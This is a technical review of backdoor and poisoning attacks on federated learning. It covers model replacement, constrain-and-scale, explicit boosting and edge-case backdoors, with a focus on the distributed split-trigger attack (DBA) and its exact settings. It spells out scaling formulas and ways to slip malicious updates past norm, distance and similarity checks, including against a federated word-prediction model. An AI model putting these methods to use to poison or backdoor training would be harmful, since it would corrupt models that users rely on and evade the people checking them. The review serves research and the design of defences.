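# Distributed backdoor attacks and split triggers in federated learning

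## Federated averaging and backdoors

In federated learning, many participants train one shared model without handing over their data. In a distributed backdoor attack, several malicious participants each train the model to react to one part of a hidden pattern. When the attacker later puts the whole pattern on an input, the model gives a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced the attack in *DBA* and reported that it worked better, lasted longer and was harder to detect than planting the whole pattern through one participant. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) argue in *SoK* that most of this advantage comes from using more attackers, and that dividing the pattern adds much less.

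### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed federated learning with phones in mind in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The photographs people take and the text they type would make excellent training data, but they are private and large in volume. In federated learning, the data stay on each phone, which acts as a client, and a central server coordinates the work in rounds.

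At the start of each round, the server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains its copy on its own examples, typically for a few passes, and sends back an update, which is the difference between its trained model and the one it received. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the global model and begins the next round. The server selects only some of the clients each round because McMahan and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding more.

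McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of two neural networks produces a useful model. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. In federated averaging, all clients start each round from the same weights. A backdoor attack also depends on this shared starting point, since whatever the attacker trains into one copy has to survive in the average.

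Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the averaging rule in the form that most of the attack literature uses:

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

G(t) is the full list of the global model's weights in round t. L_i is client i's weights after local training, so L_i − G(t) is that client's update. The sum is over the clients the server selected for the round. The global learning rate, η, sets how far the server moves the global model in response to their updates.

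The symbol n has different meanings in different papers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use n for the number of participants in the system and m for the number selected. Xie and colleagues write a formula that looks the same, but they use n for the number of selected clients and N for the total number of clients. McMahan and colleagues use n for the total number of training examples and weight each client's contribution in proportion to its share of them.

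In the usual set-up for image experiments, the server selects ten of 100 clients per round. With η = 1, the rule of Bagdasaryan and colleagues multiplies each update by 1/100, while the rule of Xie and colleagues multiplies it by 1/10 and needs η = 0.1 to reach 1/100. Using one paper's η in the other's rule without converting it therefore gives a multiplier that is wrong by a factor of ten. The multiplier matters because it shrinks malicious updates along with honest ones. Model replacement, a single-client attack, cancels this effect by scaling the malicious update up in advance.

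Backdoor studies often drop the weighting by dataset size. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these attacks, explains that a malicious client could gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset. Some papers keep the weighting, which is one of several reasons why results differ between papers.

### What the server can see

The server receives updates but never the examples behind them, though an update can still reveal a lot about those examples. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, describe a keyboard model in which certain weights change only if the user has typed a certain word, so anyone who reads the non-zero entries of that user's update can list the words.

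Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates and nothing else about them. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose one client's value is 5, the other's is 3 and the mask is 40. The server receives 45 and −37, which individually reveal nothing about either client's value, and adds them to get the correct total of 8. (The real protocol does this with remainders, so that a masked value looks uniformly random.) If a phone loses its connection halfway, the masks it shares with other clients no longer cancel. Clients therefore hold encrypted shares of one another's secrets, which the server can use to rebuild the missing masks. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. For about a thousand clients and a million weights, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without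 protection.

Secure aggregation also protects attackers because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, the server cannot tell whether a sum includes a malicious update or who sent it. Many of the defences that researchers test against backdoors work by comparing individual updates, which the protocol hides. Dao and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the server can see every update in full. Successful tests of such defences therefore apply to systems that leave individual updates readable.

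Even when the server can read clients' updates, it has trouble telling which are abnormal because clients' data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same source. Federated data are non-IID because one person's photographs, for example, don't represent everyone's. Experimenters usually imitate this by dividing a standard dataset unevenly among clients. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) explores a method that draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α. A very large α gives all clients the same mix, and an α near zero leaves each client with a single class.

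The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) still lists Dirichlet partitioning among the most widely used methods. The alternative is to use a dataset whose examples already belong to different people, such as FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that Dao and colleagues divide by writer. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Bagdasaryan and colleagues set the Dirichlet parameter α to 0.9, while Xie and colleagues chose 0.5. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Xie and colleagues used 0.01, which produces an extreme skew.

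Skewed data make honest training harder. With five of 100 clients per round, Hsu and colleagues saw the accuracy of plain federated averaging on CIFAR-10 fall to around 35% as the clients' data grew more different. Skewed data also help an attacker hide. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the purpose of training on users' devices is to learn from unusual data, so a server that rejected every unusual update would defeat that purpose.

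### Backdoors and their triggers

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network came from outside federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. They stamped a trigger, either a bright pixel or a small pattern, into the bottom right corner of images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of the stamped images to the attacker's chosen class, called the target class, and trained a network on these together with the ordinary images.

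Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger with all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a customer who tested the network on clean images would have found nothing wrong. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images stamped with the pixel. A second experiment used street signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. A real Post-it on a real stop sign near the researchers' office had the same effect.

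Gu and colleagues let the attacker run the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a much weaker attacker, who can add a few images to the training set but knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data. The attack was tested on a face recognition system with around 600,000 training images. Adding 57 images of people in purple sunglasses, all labeled as the target person, was enough to make the system identify more than 90% of test faces in those sunglasses as the target.

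In a variant of this experiment, Chen and colleagues blended the sunglasses into the training images at only 20% strength, so that a person looking through the data would hardly notice them, and used them at full strength in the test. Fifty-seven images again gave a success rate above 90%. The trigger used in training thus need not be identical to the one used in the attack. The distributed attack of Xie and colleagues also relies on a mismatch, between the pieces of the trigger that the attackers train on and the full trigger they later show.

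Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish pixel-pattern backdoors, which are triggered by a stamp on the digital image, from semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a feature of the scene or sentence itself. In their experiments, an image model classified green cars, or cars in front of a striped wall, as birds. After a certain opening phrase, a keyboard model suggested a word the attacker had chosen. Semantic backdoors don't require anyone to alter the input, so a user can trigger one without knowing it exists.

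Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider pixel-pattern backdoors weaker than semantic ones, with some reason. An attacker who can edit an image at test time could fool an untampered model without poisoning anything, by using an adversarial example, an input with small changes chosen to cause a mistake. Gu and colleagues partly answer this objection. An adversarial sticker has to carry whatever pattern happens to fool the network, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose any pattern, including an inconspicuous one. The two kinds of backdoor are also hard to separate cleanly, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues count a special hat or pair of glasses as semantic. Research on split triggers in images has mostly used pixel patterns, which are easy to cut into pieces.

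### What the attacker controls

The usual threat model gives the attacker full control of a few clients. On those clients, the attacker can change the data and labels, choose the learning rate and number of training passes, and alter the finished weights before sending them. It can also change its approach from one round to the next. It cannot change the server's rule for combining updates, or the data, training and updates of other clients. Changing only the examples is called data poisoning, while interfering with the training procedure or the update itself is called model poisoning. Most federated attacks combine the two, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023).

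It is fair to assume that an attacker can control some clients in a system that enrols ordinary phones. Malware can take over a phone, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that existing frameworks do not verify that a client has trained correctly. Papers differ more on how many clients the attacker controls and how much it knows. Dao and colleagues assume that it controls 10% of all clients, which is many phones in a system with millions of users, but that it knows nothing about the server's aggregation rule. The attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues sometimes needs only one client, but when they test evasion they assume that the attacker knows which detector the server runs.

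### How researchers measure an attack

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class when the trigger is added. Including inputs from the target class inflates the rate. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried plain data poisoning with a pixel pattern and "bird" as the target, the attack failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the test images were birds. Xie and colleagues remove images of the target class before calculating the rate.

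Clean accuracy measures how well a model performs on inputs without a trigger. It can fall much more for one class than on average. In Gu and colleagues' street-sign experiment, a backdoor triggered by a bomb sticker lowered average clean accuracy only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

A backdoor also has to last, because honest clients keep training the model and gradually overwrite it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works for even a single round, arguing that a security hole is dangerous even if someone later closes it. Persistence, a stricter measure, is the ASR a given number of rounds after the last malicious update, with only benign clients training in between. Lian and colleagues insist that attackers send no updates during those rounds. A high ASR while attackers are still sending updates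 shows only that they can keep renewing the backdoor, which Lian and colleagues call exposure.

How often the attackers take part changes what an experiment can show. In a single-shot attack, each attacker submits one update, scaled up so that averaging doesn't cancel it out, and researchers mainly measure how fast the backdoor fades afterwards. Multi-shot attacks, in which the attackers submit updates over many rounds, are used to study how easily the backdoor can be implanted. Dao and colleagues also describe a fixed-frequency design, in which an attacker takes part at fixed intervals.

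Multi-shot experiments also differ in how they select attackers for each round. Under random participation, the server samples attackers like any other client. If four of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round, about 65% of rounds contain no attacker, and all four appear together in about one round in 18,700. Under forced participation, the experimenter puts all four into every round. Xie and colleagues did this in their multi-shot tests to see differences between attacks quickly and to keep random selection from affecting the comparison. Dao and colleagues prefer random sampling because they consider it more practical. Lian and colleagues ran both, and needed a window of 200 rounds with random participation to match the expected number of malicious updates in 20 forced rounds.

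## Backdoors planted by a single client

The simplest attack for a malicious client is plain data poisoning, which Gu and colleagues used to backdoor a single network, but in federated learning the backdoor rarely survives.

### Why poisoned data alone fails

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested data poisoning with ten clients training a small classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. All ten took part in every round. One tried to make the global model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker by adding as many as 1,000 mislabeled copies of that picture to its training data. The attack had no effect, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed only 57 poisoned images without federated learning.

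When a single client relies on poisoned data, averaging dilutes its update. With 100 clients and η = 1, a client that has learned the backdoor perfectly moves the global model only 1% of the way towards its own weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that training by honest clients soon overwrites even that change. The attacker therefore has to be selected often, and even then makes slow progress. Selecting more clients per round weakens the attack further.

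### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues get round the dilution by working backwards from the averaging rule. Let X be the weights the attacker wants the global model to have after the round, backdoor included. Putting X in place of the new global model gives

X = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

The attacker controls one term of the sum, the update of its own client m. Solving for the weights that this client should submit gives

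L_m = G(t) + (n/η)(X − G(t)) − Σ' (L_i − G(t))

where Σ' adds up the updates of the other selected clients. The attacker can't see those updates. As the global model approaches convergence, however, they become small and point in different directions, so they roughly cancel. Treating their sum as zero leaves

L_m ≈ G(t) + (n/η)(X − G(t))

The attacker therefore trains X on its own device, multiplies the difference between X and the global model by the scaling factor γ = n/η, and sends the result.

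With n = 100 and η = 1, the scaling factor is 100. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the global model and 0.60 in X. If the attacker sends its update of 0.10 unscaled, the server divides it by 100 and the weight moves to 0.501. If the attacker sends 10 instead, the division gives 0.10 and the weight moves to 0.60. The honest clients' updates change this only slightly, to 0.6005 if they add up to 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to every weight, so the new global model is almost exactly X. The attacker also trained X on ordinary examples, so its accuracy on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoor.

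The factor depends on the server's settings. If the server sets η so that the new global model is the plain average of the m selected clients' models, n/η equals m, and the attacker in the same set-up has to scale by only 10. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the factor each round and test the global model each time. The guess need not be exact. In a word-prediction task where full replacement required a factor of 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues still got high backdoor accuracy with smaller factors, and larger ones did not break the model. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) reports that the size of the factor mattered more in a test with ten clients and factors from 2 to 12. Factors below ten introduced the backdoor, but only factors of ten or more made it strong.

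### Training the update to look ordinary

Scaling makes the malicious update 100 times as long as it would otherwise be. A server that can read individual updates might notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore developed constrain-and-scale, in which the attacker trains its model to minimise

α·L_class + (1 − α)·L_ano

L_class is the usual classification loss, calculated on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so it is low only when the model performs well on both. L_ano penalizes whatever the server's detector treats as abnormal, such as distance from the global model. The number α sets the balance between them. At α = 1 the attacker ignores the detector, and at lower values it accepts a weaker backdoor to make its model look more normal.

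The attacker starts training from the current global model. It replaces some examples in each batch with backdoor examples, gradually lowers the learning rate, and stops once the loss on the backdoor examples is small enough. It then multiplies the update by the scaling factor.

A simpler version, train-and-scale, is enough against a detector that checks only the length of an update. The attacker trains without any penalty, then scales the update by the largest factor that keeps it within the detector's limit. If the server keeps the limit secret, the attacker can estimate it by training several honest models and measuring their updates, because the server has to accept most honest updates. Constrain-and-scale produced a more accurate backdoor than train-and-scale against a detector that compares the direction of each submitted model with that of the global model.

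### Results on images and text

For their image experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round. They tried to make the model classify three kinds of cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature, from 12 to 30 per backdoor. The researchers held back three images of each kind and tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. Backdoor accuracy, the share of these versions that the model classified as birds, is therefore a poor measure of how well the backdoor would work on a wide range of other striped or green cars.

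One scaled update from one client immediately raised backdoor accuracy to nearly 100% without changing accuracy on ordinary images. Data poisoning failed in the same single-round test. After the scaled update, the backdoor weakened, recovered and then slowly faded. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the initial dip to the attacker's low learning rate, which keeps the attacker's model X close to the old global model, where most nearby models lack the backdoor. Honest training first moves the global model away from X, but often leads it back to a model that has the backdoor.

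In a second experiment, the attacker took part whenever the server happened to select one of its clients. Over 100 rounds, an attacker controlling a single client, 1% of the total, did as well on average as a data-poisoning attacker controlling 20%.

Model replacement also worked with a pixel pattern, but the attacker had to train on 20,000 clean images, compared with 640 for the car backdoors. Otherwise, the model classified almost everything as a bird.

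The word-prediction backdoor makes the model predict a word chosen by the attacker, such as a brand name. The clients were about 80,000 Reddit users, and the server selected 100 of them per round. The scaling factor was again 100, because η was 800. An attacker who controlled eight users, or 0.01% of the clients, achieved a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%, while the model predicts ordinary words correctly at most about 20% of the time.

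With eight attacking clients among 80,000, the server selects an attacker on average only once in total over 100 rounds, and the chance that it never selects one is more than a third. A mean of 50% is therefore to be expected from an attack that usually succeeds when an attacker is selected.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two different figures for the number of clients that data poisoning would need to match model replacement. The figure is 400 (0.5% of users) in their introduction and about 2,000 (2.5%) in their results section. Model replacement therefore needs either 50 or 250 times fewer clients. The advantage is very large either way, but anyone who quotes the ratio should say which figure it comes from.

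### Boosting only the malicious part

Bhagoji and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time and developed a different form of scaling. Their attacker controls one client and wants the global model to misclassify particular inputs, usually just one. This is a narrower goal than a backdoor because the attack has no trigger that would work on other images.

In explicit boosting, the malicious client trains on the chosen input with the wrong label and multiplies the resulting update by the number of clients. In a test with ten clients on Fashion-MNIST, the chosen input was a picture of a sandal. After three rounds, the global model was highly confident that it was a sneaker, and it still learned to classify the other pictures well.

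The attack was easy to notice, however. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed two checks that a server could run. In the first, the server adds a client's update to the global model and compares its accuracy with that of a model built from everyone else's updates. In the second, it measures how far the client's update lies from all the others. A model trained only to mislabel a sandal does badly on everything else, so the boosted update failed both checks.

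They then gave the attacker a loss with three terms:

λ·L(chosen inputs) + L(own ordinary data) + ρ·‖update − average honest update from the previous round‖

The first term introduces the error, the second maintains accuracy, and the third keeps the update close to what honest clients recently sent. The boosting factor λ applies only to the first term. When the server allowed an accuracy gap of ten percentage points, this update passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, while the simple version never did.

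To pass the server's checks more often, Bhagoji and colleagues used alternating minimization, which separates the aim of planting the backdoor from the aim of hiding it. The client takes a step that makes the model more likely to mislabel the chosen input, and multiplies that step by the boosting factor. It then takes several steps, ten in their experiment, that restore accuracy and bring the weights back towards those of honest clients. It repeats this cycle until it meets both aims. The update's distances from honest updates then overlapped with the distances among honest updates, and its accuracy was close to the global model's.

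The attacker can also use the global model's changes in earlier rounds to estimate the other clients' upcoming updates, and allow for them during training. With alternating minimization, this raised the global model's confidence in the wrong label from 34% to 89% in the third round.

Replacing the average did not stop the attack either. Krum, which adopts only the update closest to its neighbours, selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker needed a boosting factor of only 2 because Krum does not dilute the update by averaging. Under the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each weight separately, the attacker needed no boosting and reached a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. Both tests used ten clients with IID data, which Bhagoji and colleagues chose because a malicious client is easier to pick out when the honest clients are similar.

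### The dispute over boosting and forgetting

Each group criticised the other's method. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe explicit boosting as a higher learning rate on the malicious examples, and argue that it leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses one skill while it trains on another. In their view, the attacker would have to take part in every round to maintain the error, and should lower its learning rate instead. They also say that the method changes the label of one image and works only on small networks.

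Bhagoji and colleagues object that multiplying the whole update, as model replacement does, is ineffective before the global model has converged. They also found that scaling up an update from plain data poisoning damages the global model, because scaling magnifies everything else the client has learned as well as the intended error.

Both criticisms have some support. Bhagoji and colleagues' main experiments keep the attacker in every round, so they can't show how long the error would last without it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' results confirm that timing matters for replacement. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last. Early in training, honest updates are large and point in a common direction, so their sum is far from the zero that the derivation assumes.

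Model replacement suits an attacker that may get only one chance late in training, while boosting suits one that is present from the start. An attacker doesn't control when the server selects it, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that deployed models keep training after they converge, so it is likely to get a late chance.

### Whether the threat is realistic

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) doubted that these attacks would work under realistic conditions. They used EMNIST digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with each writer as one client and 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in the earlier studies, honest clients could hold correctly labeled examples of the same kind, so their training could correct the error.

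The attack depended heavily on how many clients the attacker controlled. Sun and colleagues compared 3.3% of clients, which puts about one attacker in every round, with 0.33%, which puts one in every tenth round. They concluded that success declines once the share falls below 1%. They also note that a real system might have ten million phones or more, so an attacker would need to control at least 100,000 phones to reach 1%. The attack also became harder when the attacker targeted more writers, because the model had to learn more exceptions and honest clients had more examples that could undo them.

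Sun and colleagues then tested norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update whose length (norm) exceeds a limit M down to that limit. They assumed that the attacker knew M and kept within it. The defence works because model replacement requires the attacker to scale up its update. With 30 clients per round, the attacker has to multiply its update by about 30, so a limit of 3 means the update can have a norm of only 0.1 before scaling. In most rounds 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so clipping had little effect on honest clients. A limit of 3 largely stopped the attack and had almost no effect on accuracy. A limit of 5 did not, but adding a small amount of random noise to the weights after clipping reduced the attack further. Sun and colleagues call this weak differential privacy because the noise is of the kind that protects users' privacy, but is too small to give a meaningful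 guarantee.

These defences were less effective in later tests. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tried them on EMNIST with 2,400 clients and one attacker. Clipping cut the attack's accuracy from 88% to 37%, whereas they report that it fell from 89% to 5% in Sun and colleagues' tests. In their own tests, clipping with weak noise cut it to 16%, and enough noise for a real privacy guarantee cut it to between 6% and 10%, with a limited loss in the model's accuracy.

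The accuracy loss from clipping and noise also varies with the task. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) simulated 10,000 clients on CIFAR-10, 100 of them malicious, and gave each client five images from a single class. A clipping limit of 10 left the attack fully successful. A limit of 5 cut its success to 13.6%, and a limit of 1 cut it to 1.4% but also lowered the model's accuracy from 83% to 69%. Adding noise lowered accuracy by at least 12% even without attackers. Sun and colleagues had no general method for choosing the clipping limit or the amount of noise, and these results suggest that settings that barely reduce accuracy on handwritten digits can reduce it substantially on other tasks.

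### Rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied to Sun and colleagues with edge-case backdoors, which instead target inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in anyone's data. For CIFAR-10, they collected pictures of Southwest Airlines planes and labeled them as trucks. For handwritten digits, they took 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records and labeled them as 1s. Honest clients have no such examples, so their training does little to erase the error.

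Even plain data poisoning can work if the attacker chooses rare inputs and mixes them with ordinary examples in the right proportion. The backdoor was weak when the dataset contained too few rare examples or only rare examples.

In stronger versions of the attack, the client also limits how far its weights move from the global model during training. If they are beyond a chosen distance after some training steps, the client pulls them back to that distance. This technique, called projected gradient descent, keeps the update within the server's clipping limit. The attacker can combine it with model replacement by scaling the update only as far as the limit allows.

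Wang and colleagues put an attacker into one round in ten and tested several defences, including norm clipping, weak noise and Krum. Carefully tuned attacks using projected gradient descent defeated all of them. Data poisoning alone defeated clipping but usually failed against Krum, because unconstrained training on the poisoned data produces an unusually large update. When randomly selected attackers made up 0.5% to 5% of clients, smaller shares slowed the attack, but it still succeeded if training ran long enough. Larger amounts of noise suppressed the backdoor but reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

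The defences also harmed honest clients with unusual data. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labeled images of Southwest planes, Krum never accepted their updates, so the model could not learn from the data that could have corrected it.

How far this answers Sun and colleagues depends on whether honest clients hold the relevant examples. Sun and colleagues gave honest clients correct versions of the targeted digits, and Wang and colleagues mostly did not. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples, correctly labeled, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong, and it weakened further when honest clients held 90%. The two studies are consistent if clipping works well against errors that honest clients' data contradict but poorly against other errors. Honest data would not contradict a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern the attacker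 designed, since no honest client has images with that pattern.

Wang and colleagues do not expect errors from an edge-case backdoor to occur often or to affect many users. They are concerned about small groups, such as people whose clothing or handwriting is rare in the training data.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, under a condition on the network's internal activations, any network that adversarial examples can fool has a version with slightly different weights that contains a backdoor. Ruling out backdoors altogether is therefore at least as hard as ruling out adversarial examples, which nobody knew how to do. The proof doesn't show that an attacker with a few clients can steer federated training towards those weights, so defences that act during training could still work.

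### Several clients with one goal

An attacker with several clients can split the scaled update among them. If the scaling factor is 100 and five malicious clients take part in the same round, each can scale by 20, and the server's sum is the same as if one client had scaled by 100. Bagdasaryan et al. and Sun et al. both divide the update this way. In a word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan et al., five attackers among 100 clients kept their updates within the normal range of lengths and still reached 50% backdoor accuracy.

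An attacker can also avoid scaling its updates by controlling more clients. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) studied Sybils, false identities that let one attacker join a system as several clients. Ten honest clients trained a simple digit classifier, each holding the images of one digit. The Sybils trained normally on 1s labeled as 7s. The final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one Sybil and 96.2% with two.

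Plain poisoning succeeds here because only one honest client had any 1s, and the two Sybils outnumbered it. The result is therefore weak evidence about systems in which many honest clients hold the targeted class. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) describes a related effect for backdoors. When compromised clients all pull the global model towards the same backdoored model, the attack needs fewer of them as the honest clients' data differ more.

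Attackers who share a goal tend to send similar updates, which can give them away. Fung and colleagues used this in FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates keep pointing in similar directions. Against Krum, however, similarity helps the attackers. Panda and colleagues explain that identical updates from a few attackers are at zero distance from each other, while updates from honest clients with varied data are far apart, so Krum tends to pick an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that attackers could evade a similarity check by splitting the malicious update into perpendicular components and giving one to each client. The attacker would train the whole backdoor into one model before splitting the update.

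Cao, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Distributed Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, used "distributed" for a simpler attack in which several colluding clients each add mislabeled examples to their own data, without a trigger. They measured how success varied with the number of attackers and the number of poisoned examples. They also proposed a defence, Sniper, which looks for the largest group of local models that all resemble one another and ignores the rest. Sniper reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% even when a third of the clients were malicious. The attackers all pursued the same complete task, as Fung and colleagues' Sybils had done, and each additional client only contributed more of the same kind of poisoned data.

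## How the 2020 distributed backdoor attack splits a trigger

In federated learning, the server combines what many clients have learned from different data. Xie and colleagues thought that giving every malicious client the same complete task did not take advantage of this main feature. Several malicious clients could instead each train the model on one part of a backdoor, and averaging would combine the parts.

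In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) of Xie and colleagues, each malicious client gets one piece of the full trigger. They call the older approach, which uses the full trigger, "centralized", and acknowledge in a footnote that the term still applies when several clients all train on the full trigger. In their main experiments, however, they compare DBA with a single client that has the full trigger.

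### One bar for each attacker

The MNIST experiment has four attackers. The full trigger is four white bars in the top left corner of the image, in two rows of two. Each bar is one pixel high and four pixels wide, with two-pixel gaps between bars, so the trigger covers 16 of the image's 784 pixels. The target class is the digit 2. The attackers agree in advance on the trigger, the target and who takes which bar, and after that they don't need to communicate.

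When the server selects one of these attackers, the attacker stamps its own bar onto 20 of the 64 images in each batch, changes their labels to 2, and leaves the rest unchanged. It makes ten passes over its data at a learning rate of 0.05, while honest clients make one pass at 0.1. The other three attackers do the same with their own bars, so no client trains on an image that carries all four. To use the backdoor, an attacker puts all four bars on a picture of, say, a 7, and the model should read it as a 2.

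Xie and colleagues write the goal of attacker i as finding the local weights that maximise

Σ(poisoned) P[G(t+1)(R(x, φ_i*)) = τ] + Σ(clean) P[G(t+1)(x) = y]

The first sum runs over the examples the attacker poisons, and the second over the rest of the attacker's data. R is the function that stamps a trigger onto an example x, τ is the target class, and y is the correct label. The first sum is large when the next global model, G(t+1), assigns stamped examples to the target class, and the second is large when the model classifies ordinary examples correctly.

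The symbol φ describes the full trigger by its size, gap and location, which for MNIST are 4, 2 and 0. φ_i* is the pair {φ, O(i)}, where O(i) is the rule that selects attacker i's piece of the trigger. In the MNIST experiment, O(1) selects one bar, O(2) another, and so on. Replacing φ_i* with φ gives the objective of an attacker that trains on the full trigger, so the two attacks differ only in what the attacker stamps onto its images. Xie and colleagues also list the scaling factor and the number of rounds between attacks in the first sum, but these determine how much the attackers scale their updates and when they submit them.

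An attacker can't calculate G(t+1) during training because it depends on updates that other clients have yet to send. Instead, the attacker trains its own copy of the model with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The two sums have equal weight, so the attacker controls the balance between them through the poison ratio, the share of each batch that it poisons. Unlike the constrain-and-scale method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the objective has no term that rewards an update for looking normal, so any gain in stealth has to come from the smaller trigger pieces.

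### Loan records and other triggers

Splitting a trigger also works on tabular data. Xie and colleagues tested it on LOAN, a dataset of more than 1.8 million records from the lending company Lending Club. The model predicts a loan's status from 91 features. Each of the 51 clients holds the loans from one US state, so the differences between clients reflect real differences between states.

The full trigger sets six features to values slightly above the highest in the data. The features include the borrower's number of bankruptcies, tax liens and overdue accounts, which had little influence on a clean model's predictions. Three attackers split the trigger, and each changes two features. The target class is a status for loans that were repaid but did not meet the lender's credit policy. Fewer than 2,000 loans have this status, so a clean model would rarely predict it by chance.

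The four experiments had the following settings:

| Dataset | Clients | Attackers | Piece per attacker | Target class | Poisoned examples per batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAN | 51 | 3 | 2 features | Repaid, outside credit policy | 10 |
| MNIST | 100 | 4 | 1 × 4 pixels | Digit 2 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 4 | 1 × 6 pixels | Bird | 5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 | 4 | 2 × 10 pixels | Bullfrog | 20 |

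Lian and colleagues point out that the poison ratios differ between the submitted and final versions of the DBA paper. The table uses those from the final version. On every dataset, the attackers made more passes over their data than honest clients did. Their learning rate was half that of honest clients, except on Tiny-ImageNet, where the rates were equal.

### Two attack schedules

Xie and colleagues ran each experiment on both a multi-shot and a single-shot schedule. They modelled the multi-shot schedule on plain data poisoning and the single-shot schedule on model replacement, the two attacks that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had compared.

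In the multi-shot schedule, all the DBA attackers take part in every round, and the server adds randomly chosen honest clients to bring the total to ten. In the comparison run, the single attacker with the full trigger also takes part in every round. On the image datasets, the attacks begin only once the global model has converged (round 10 for MNIST, 20 for Tiny-ImageNet and 200 for CIFAR-10). When DBA began in the first round, clean accuracy stayed low and training had difficulty converging. Xie and colleagues released clean pretrained models with their code so that others can start their attacks from the same point.

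Forced participation favors DBA, since a server that drew clients at random would almost never select all four attackers in the same round. Dao and colleagues compared split and full triggers under random selection on CIFAR-10, with the same number of trigger pixels for both attacks. Averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the attack success rate was 37.8% for the split trigger and 58.2% for the full one. DBA became stronger and lasted longer when they restored participation conditions like those of the original paper.

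In the single-shot schedule on MNIST, the four DBA attackers each submit one scaled update, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. The single attacker with the full trigger submits its update in round 18, so both attacks end in that round and only honest clients train afterward.

### The scaling factor

The DBA paper gives the wrong formula for the scaling factor. It defines the factor as γ = η/N, where N is the total number of clients, and cites Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who derived the inverse, N/η. With the single-shot settings of η = 0.1 and N = 100, the printed formula gives 0.001, which would make the malicious update a thousand times smaller before the server averaged it.

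Xie and colleagues report using γ = 100, the right value for their averaging rule, which multiplies each update by η/n = 0.1/10 = 0.01. Lian and colleagues describe the result as an effective scale, γη/n, of 1, which amounts to full model replacement.

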